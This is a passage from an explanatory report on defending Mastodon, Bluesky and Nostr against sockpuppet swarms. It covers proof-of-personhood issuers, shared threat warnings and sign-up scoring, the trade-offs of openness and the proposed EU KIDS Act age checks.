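An issuer can close, change its rules or lose permission to operate. The British identity company Yoti was due to withdraw its app in Spain on 10 September 2026 after a €950,000 fine over biometric data. Rijo (2026), in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain*, reports that existing users would keep the app but get no more updates, and that the app could return after an appeal. A server that relied on only one such app would then need another way to admit new users in Spain.

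World's parent company announced layoffs in June 2026, and InternetUA reports that its heads of information security and of legal affairs and privacy had left in the preceding months. This doesn't show that World IDs are unsafe, but an identity system has to keep working after its managers leave. World also has a currency to promote, and two of the financial firms that Torpey names as early partners for the Zoom product had bought it, either directly or through their cryptocurrency arms.

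Deletion orders also create a technical problem. An issuer detects repeat enrolments by comparing each applicant with its records. If it has to delete everything derived from a person's irises, it may no longer recognize that person and could issue them a second credential. Thailand's order covered 1.2 million scans, about 7% of World's total.

A dishonest issuer is the most serious risk, because the privacy that protects users also hides forged credentials. The issuer can add 10,000 keys of its own to the list, and each will produce valid proofs. Outsiders can count the keys on a public list but cannot tell which belong to people. Audits could catch some forgeries, and having several issuers limits the reliance on any one of them, but a server's owner still cannot be certain that an account with a valid proof belongs to a person.

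### Use on Mastodon, Bluesky and Nostr

Proof of personhood has little documented use on decentralized social networks. World's main partners are companies that control their own services, such as Zoom and Tinder. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that even with their help, World has struggled to persuade ordinary people to sign up. In May 2025, Reddit was considering outside services to verify that users are human, according to Biometric Update. Reddit can make that decision for all its users, while Mastodon's developers can only offer the feature to thousands of server owners.

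A company called Fedi has published a design that would work with Nostr. A verifier from the user's own community checks that the user is unique and scores their trustworthiness. If the score is high enough, the verifier signs the user's Nostr key while it is "blinded", or mathematically disguised. The user then removes the disguise and has a signed key that the verifier cannot link to them, provided the verifier has also signed keys for many other people.

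Nostr suits this approach because the same key identifies an account across the whole network, so one signature verifies it everywhere. But readers have to decide which communities' verifiers to believe, and someone who belongs to four communities could have four verified keys. The score also combines whether someone is a distinct human with whether the community trusts them, so a distinct human the community does not yet trust would fail, and a friendly sockpuppet operator who turned up in person would pass.

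Bluesky's labelers could also introduce personhood checks without every host's agreement. A labeler could use its own name as the setting and attach a "distinct person" label to one account per credential. Ten rented credentials would then get ten labels, whether the accounts were on one PDS or on thousands. Alice could get a label for her main account and leave a second one unlabelled, and the labeler would have no code linking the two. People who did not trust the labeler's choice of issuers could ignore its labels. The swarm could still post from unlabelled accounts, as could everyone else without a credential. Subscribers who hid all unlabelled accounts would therefore see an almost empty network at first.

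## Shared defences and the price of openness

Most people currently have no personhood label, so hiding every account without one would keep them out along with most swarms. Other defences also make a network less open, but in different ways, because "open" can mean at least six things on a social network.

### Six kinds of openness

Open registration lets anyone create an account without approval. Open federation lets a server exchange posts with servers its administrator has never heard of. Pseudonymity lets people post without linking an account to their legal name or their other accounts. Public data lets anyone read and search what accounts post, like and follow. Someone with a cheap rented machine can run a small server on the same terms as a large company. The owner of a useful bot, such as one that posts flood warnings, can connect it to the network.

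These freedoms can conflict. Open registration on mastodon.social let in so much spam in 2023 that Hachyderm limited the whole server, which made federation less open. Public data threatens pseudonymity, because a program that finds sockpuppets by comparing when accounts post and what they like could also link the account where someone posts about software to the one where they post about an illness. The website The Nexus urges software makers to turn on authorized fetch by default because it reduces harassment, but the setting would also make it harder for outside researchers to look for swarms.

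Administrators can easily exclude useful bots by accident. Read literally, the "Only human users" rule that Szell added to datasci.social forbids even a declared bot that posts new research papers. The Welsh server toot.wales instead charges AI agents $100 to process an account and $10 for each email to its staff. In September, jaz (2026), who helps run the server, published a message from an agent that had registered before reading this policy. The agent, which signed as "Arkady", apologized, explained that it could not meet the terms, and asked for its account to be deleted. Only agents that disclose what they are will face such a fee, and a sockpuppet's operator would not disclose that the account is automated.

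| Defence | Openness it reduces | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written applications and fees | Open registration, and pseudonymity if people pay by card | Newcomers, people who cannot pay, volunteers who read the applications |
| Coordination detection | Pseudonymity | Wrongly flagged fans and activists, volunteers who review the flags |
| Defederation and denylists | Open federation, freedom to run a small server | Honest users of blocked servers, owners of obscure ones |
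| Filters based on follows | Open federation, since strangers' posts stay hidden | Newcomers and isolated communities |
| Proof of personhood | Open registration, pseudonymity, room for bots | People who cannot or will not enrol |
| Shared sign-up scoring | Open registration, pseudonymity | Applicants whose details resemble an attacker's |
| Authorized fetch | Public data | Researchers, users of software that it disrupts |

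Some people in these groups are harmed more than others. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, reports that users of AskHistorians, a Reddit forum Gilbert helps moderate, increasingly accuse one another of being AI or using it. The accused are often real experts, including one famous historian. Many have disabilities or are still learning English. The moderators delete public accusations, but they have also banned real people by mistake. Gilbert has seen people withdraw after a false flag even though they could appeal. This is one moderator's experience rather than a count, but Dawkins and colleagues gave a similar warning about automatic detectors.

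### Sharing warnings

A volunteer running one small server lacks the records and the time to investigate a swarm alone, so administrators have good reason to pool the work. *Labour pains* (2025), a study based on interviews with people from seven Mastodon servers and a representative of IFTAS, found that servers tend to choose measures that suit their own communities, and that there is a tension between centralisation and decentralisation throughout the network. Administrators who pool the work face this tension in practice, because they have to settle who collects the information and who acts on it.

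Banks and power companies have long warned one another about attacks through information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. IFTAS's *Social Web Information Sharing and Analysis Centre (SW-ISAC)* describes one for services that use ActivityPub, the AT Protocol or Nostr. Administrators, developers, hosting companies and security specialists can join by invitation, and any member can nominate another. Members must use Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Whoever supplies a warning chooses how far it may travel, using a standard set of labels called the Traffic Light Protocol:

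| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the people who took part in the original exchange |
| AMBER+STRICT | Colleagues in the recipient's organization who need it |
| AMBER | Those colleagues and the organization's clients |
| GREEN | The wider community, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

Suppose the administrator of b.example notices that thirty suspicious applicants used email addresses at the same obscure domain, and warns other administrators. If the warning is labelled AMBER+STRICT, they may share it with fellow moderators but may not post it publicly. Each administrator then decides whether to block the domain, so a mistaken warning does harm only where somebody acts on it. IFTAS has considered letting members feed shared resources directly into their own software, which would save time but remove that human check.

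Jisc, which runs the network connecting British universities, explains why such groups usually need a middleman. A victim may want to report an attack anonymously, but others want to know who is reporting before they act. A third party can vouch for a source without naming it, but this costs money, so ISAC membership is often expensive. IFTAS has little money for such work.

Invitations keep out strangers, including new administrators, who probably need the most help. A patient attacker could still earn a nomination by running a server without incident for a year, unless IFTAS checks nominees in some other way.

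At its launch the centre covered spam, disinformation and coordinated inauthentic behaviour, including fake accounts that exist mainly to mislead people. IFTAS left sockpuppets, account takeovers and astroturfing (faked grassroots support) to be added later, if at all. A large swarm would still have counted as coordinated behaviour, but a moderator's concern about two or three accounts in a local argument might have been out of scope.

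### Sharing scores

Somebody still has to read a warning and decide what to do about it. Fediponics, the moderation tool that some administrators used against the "Boom Protocol" accounts, automates more of the work. The service's own description, quoted by Downes (2026), says that it scores every new sign-up, catches bots before they post and shares "threat signals" across servers. Fediponics (2026) announced a full demonstration for 6 October.

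An applicant who looks ordinary on b.example may have applied to forty other servers that morning, and only a shared service would detect this. But the service can compare applicants only if servers send it information about them. Before turning it on, an administrator needs to know which details it receives, how long it keeps them, and whether it can reject people without a moderator's approval.

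Sharing also changes the cost of a mistake. Suppose three servers each wrongly reject 5% of honest applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all three reject the same honest person is

$$0.05^3 = 0.000125$$

or 1 in 8,000. If all three rely on one shared score, the chance is 1 in 20. Someone with a university network address that an attacker has also used could find every server closed, with no obvious place to appeal.

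Fediponics publishes its core software, so an administrator can read how it scores people and run it free on a single server. If the service closed, those administrators could keep running the software, but without signals from anyone else. Downes noticed in October that the Fediponics code page on GitHub seemed to have disappeared.

*Evolving Mastodon's Trust & Safety Features* proposes a way to reduce dependence on any one service. The undated proposal is by someone who had managed mastodon.social's infrastructure since December 2022. An administrator would choose several providers. When someone signed up, the server would get advice from each provider, combine the answers, perhaps by averaging their scores, and make the final decision itself. It could act immediately or queue the case for a moderator. A log would record each action so that moderators could reverse mistakes. The administrator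 could let a provider suspend users but not block whole servers.

The proposal suggests sending less data to providers that the administrator trusts less:

| Provider | Data it might receive |
|---|---|
| One that the administrator runs | Everything, including network addresses, email addresses and posts |
| A nonprofit that the server belongs to | Links to posts, shortened network addresses, email addresses replaced by codes |
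| An outside service that only exchanges warnings | Information about posts without their text, the network each user connects through, email domains |

A shortened network address could belong to any of 256 connections, which makes the user somewhat harder to identify. The codes that stand in for email addresses protect users less than they appear to. Two servers can discover that someone has applied to both with the same email address only if they turn it into the same code, so anyone who knows how to make the codes can guess an address, calculate its code and search for it. A provider's employee might learn that a particular person had applied to a server for people with an embarrassing illness.

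Using several providers limits what an attacker can do by taking over one of them. Suppose a server rejects applicants whose average score is above 0.5, where 1 means the account is certainly fake. Three honest providers give a sockpuppet 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. If an attacker takes over one provider and changes its score from 0.9 to 0, the average falls to about 0.57, and the server still rejects the account. With only two providers, scores of 0.9 and 0 average 0.45, and the sockpuppet gets in. But the proposal would also let providers use one another's signals, and three providers that consult the same list of bad addresses will make the same mistakes.

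An attacker could also knock the providers offline. If the servers that rely on them then accept everybody, the attacker can register freely, and if they refuse everybody, nobody can register. Queuing applications for human review avoids both results but brings back the work that the providers were supposed to save. A provider can also disappear for ordinary reasons, as IFTAS's CARIAD data service did in July 2026.

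Mastodon has since taken up the general idea. Its *Fediverse Auxiliary Service Provider Specifications* (2024) set out how outside services can connect to any fediverse server. They give spam detection as an example of such a service, but by February 2025 the drafts covered only the basic connection, a test service, and search and discovery. Sharing posts with a search engine is also much easier than sharing applicants' email addresses, because the posts are already public.

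### Warnings that attackers can read

During the "Boom Protocol" registrations, IFTAS published a web page that asked administrators to discuss fixes in private but also reproduced one administrator's filter in full. The filter blocked sign-up requests that carried the name of a common programming tool, and whoever wrote the sign-up script could probably have changed that name by editing one line. The administrator had already posted the filter publicly, so reprinting it may have done little extra harm. Still, IFTAS could hardly share a fix with administrators it didn't know without also revealing it to the attacker.

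Whether a private or a public warning protects more depends on how quickly the attacker can react. If a private warning reached 50 servers and worked for 30 days, it would give 1,500 server-days of protection. A public warning that reached 1,000 servers would give only 1,000 server-days if the attacker read it and changed the script after a day, but 7,000 if the change took a week. Publication therefore suits features that are hard to change, such as the shared targets of accounts sold as followers.

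Keeping a filter secret also protects it only for a while, because the attacker can see which sign-ups fail and vary them until one succeeds. An honest applicant rejected by a secret rule has no way to find out why. Administrators could share a filter privately at first and publish it once the attacker has moved on, but anyone outside the private group would get it too late.

### Does stopping a swarm require a central authority?

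All of this cooperation is voluntary and depends on people with little time. That makes a more drastic argument tempting:

1. Accounts are free.
2. Language models make a single account hard to tell from a person.
3. No server sees the whole network.
4. Therefore, only a central identity system or a central observer can stop swarms.

Stanford's *Common Abuses on Mastodon* makes the milder claim that the lack of a central moderation function makes online abuse harder to combat, and few people who run servers would disagree.

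Accounts are not quite free. Sunny Garden noted that even the spammers of 2023 needed automated tools, working email addresses and hundreds of network addresses. If IntelEye's co-founder was right that only about 1,000 of its 10,000 purchased accounts worked, each working account cost about ten times the price paid per account. On Nostr, though, or on a server that the swarm's operator owns, a new account costs almost nothing. Even where accounts cost more, the argument holds as long as they are cheap compared with what a government would pay for influence.

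The claim about single accounts is stronger. The account fediversereport, which shares Hof's newsletter, asked how people can build a community "when you cannot distinguish between an LLM and a human anymore". Replies suggested a web of trust, library cards and handwritten application letters. Kingsbury had already encountered this problem at woof.group. But a swarm's accounts have to work together to be useful, and investigators can sometimes recognize a group even when no single member looks suspicious.

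No Mastodon server has data on the whole network, but almost anyone can examine Bluesky's public activity, as Post-X Society did. On the fediverse, IFTAS and Antibot4Navalny reconstructed much of the Pravda operation by combining two partial views of it. Investigators mainly lack access to the private records that each server keeps.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Douceur showed that a large network without an authority cannot guarantee one identity per person in practice, but he did not show that an authority can stop swarms. Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok each have an owner who can see every account, and the Iranian, Chinese and Israeli campaigns that the *New York Times* described in 2026 ran on those platforms. A central identity check would make each account more expensive, but an operator could still rent real people's credentials.

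Counting people across a whole network may also be unnecessary. The moderators of a server for 300 gardeners need confidence only in its own members, and may know many of them. Defenders of central measures reply that people join these networks partly to hear from strangers, and that a swarm can fill an election hashtag with posts that look like public opinion. A few sockpuppets can also easily capture a small group. Local knowledge can protect a community's decisions about itself, especially in a formal vote, but it doesn't help anyone judge a hashtag that draws posts from thousands of servers.

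Limiting the reach of new accounts does little against a swarm unless something also limits their number. If each newcomer could mention only five strangers a day, a thousand of them could still mention 5,000.

A limit on the receiving side avoids this multiplication. If Alice's app shows her at most ten messages a day from strangers, she sees no more than ten whether the swarm has a thousand accounts or a million. But if the swarm sends 90 of every 100 such messages and the app chooses at random, about nine of Alice's ten will come from the swarm, and she will miss most messages from honest strangers. To choose better, the app would need some measure of trust, which would create the same difficulties for newcomers as reputation systems do.

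Public data lets many people look for false accounts, so users don't all have to trust the same observer. On the Dutch trap server, outsiders found false accounts that Bluesky had missed. Defenders of central observation can reply that Bluesky had already banned most of the accounts there, that only the company could hide the rest from most users, and that volunteers stop looking when they run out of time. Public records also help attackers choose their targets. Bluesky's experience supports having a well-funded observer whose work outsiders can check, which is a weaker conclusion than the one the argument for central observation draws.

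Attackers have to attract readers as well as register accounts, and the operations documented on Mastodon and Bluesky mostly failed to do so. Supporters of central measures reply that language models keep making it cheaper to run a friendly, attentive account, while volunteers have no more time than before. Past failures are therefore only limited reassurance.

Their strongest reply is that decentralized networks already depend on central bodies. The "Boom Protocol" filter that IFTAS reproduced ran on Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, and email checks rely on Google and Microsoft. These companies never agreed to protect the fediverse, and a public authority with written rules and a right of appeal might be more accountable. This is a good reason to give people better ways to challenge decisions. It is a weaker reason to create a compulsory authority, because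 an administrator can replace Cloudflare but could not leave an identity system that every other server required.

### Age checks and volunteer servers

Compulsory checks may come to these networks for a different reason: child safety. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, made on 17 September 2026, would stop children under 15 from opening their own accounts on certain social networks and video platforms. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, explains that parents could set up a restricted account for a child of 13 or 14. Services would also have to apply various protections for minors to all users except those an age check had shown to be over 18. The European Parliament and the member states are still discussing the proposal, so no server has to comply with it yet.

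Existing EU law places fewer duties on small services. The Digital Services Act exempts micro and small enterprises from its general duty to protect minors and from publishing annual moderation reports. *Exclusion of micro and small enterprises*, from Bulgaria's communications regulator (CRC), defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Almost all volunteer servers are far below these limits.

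The proposed law has no exemption based on size. *The Platform, Singular* (Hof, 2026) quotes the Commission's reasoning that small firms "may equally provide harms to minors", and reports that the Commission could not estimate what compliance would cost them. The reasoning has some force, since a predator can reach a child on a server with a hundred members. But the owner of that server, unlike Instagram, probably has no legal department to work out what the rules require.

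In the German legal overview *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, Dreyer explains that the planned age limit would cover any social network with at least one of several risky features, such as contact with strangers, which Mastodon allows. Providers would have six months to establish whether account holders were under 15, and would then have to deactivate every account whose owner's age they could not determine. The rules would apply to any service available to people in the EU, wherever its provider was based.

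Public authorities' services would be exempt, along with nonprofit encyclopedias and some other sites. Penfrat (2026) noticed that the European Commission had exempted its own Mastodon server.

Hof argues that even a willing administrator could not meet all the requirements. One is that strangers cannot see a minor's posts by default. A Mastodon server can restrict the posts to followers the minor has accepted, but it sends copies to those followers' servers, which other people control. The proposal also forbids the administrator from telling those servers that the account belongs to a minor.

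In its response of 30 November 2026, IFTAS took no position on whether age checks are a good idea. It argued that volunteers could not afford certified checks from outside companies, and that most of their servers are not "enterprises" under EU law because they carry on no economic activity. It asked lawmakers to exempt registered nonprofits below the small-enterprise limits, as well as non-commercial services run by volunteers. It also asked for legal protection for developers whose software other people run. It suggested that parents could restrict apps through a child's phone and its app store, both of which the proposal already covers.

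IFTAS warned that without such changes, services hosted in the EU would have to close or risk breaking the law. Of the services in its survey, 33.5% are hosted in Germany and 12.7% in France. The warning is a prediction from an organization that represents administrators, and regulators might never pursue a server with a hundred users. But an owner with no legal entity to bear the liability may not want to take that risk, and moving the server abroad would not remove the duty. Operators in the survey most often requested legal templates and regulatory guidance, which suggests that many want to comply but don't know how.

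Age checks would do little to stop swarms, because they do not limit anyone to one account. Dreyer also notes that providers could skip the check for an existing account if other evidence, such as the Commission's example of the account's creation date, made them highly certain that the owner was old enough. Old accounts would then be worth more to people who buy or steal them. Honest users would still have to prove their age. In *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy*, an article for the digital-rights group EFF, Schmon (2026) objects that the law would undermine everyone's privacy.

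Governments can write narrower rules. Australia's ban on social media for under-16s took effect in December 2025 and applies to ten major platforms, with fines of up to A$49.5 million, according to Slaughter and May's *Protecting children online*. LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* reports that Britain has introduced a ban for the same age group. A Swedish proposal would still require large companies to check ages but would exempt social media run by individuals, associations and small businesses, including small servers run by volunteers, according to Anders_S's *EU:s Kids Act kan bli ett fiasko* (2026).
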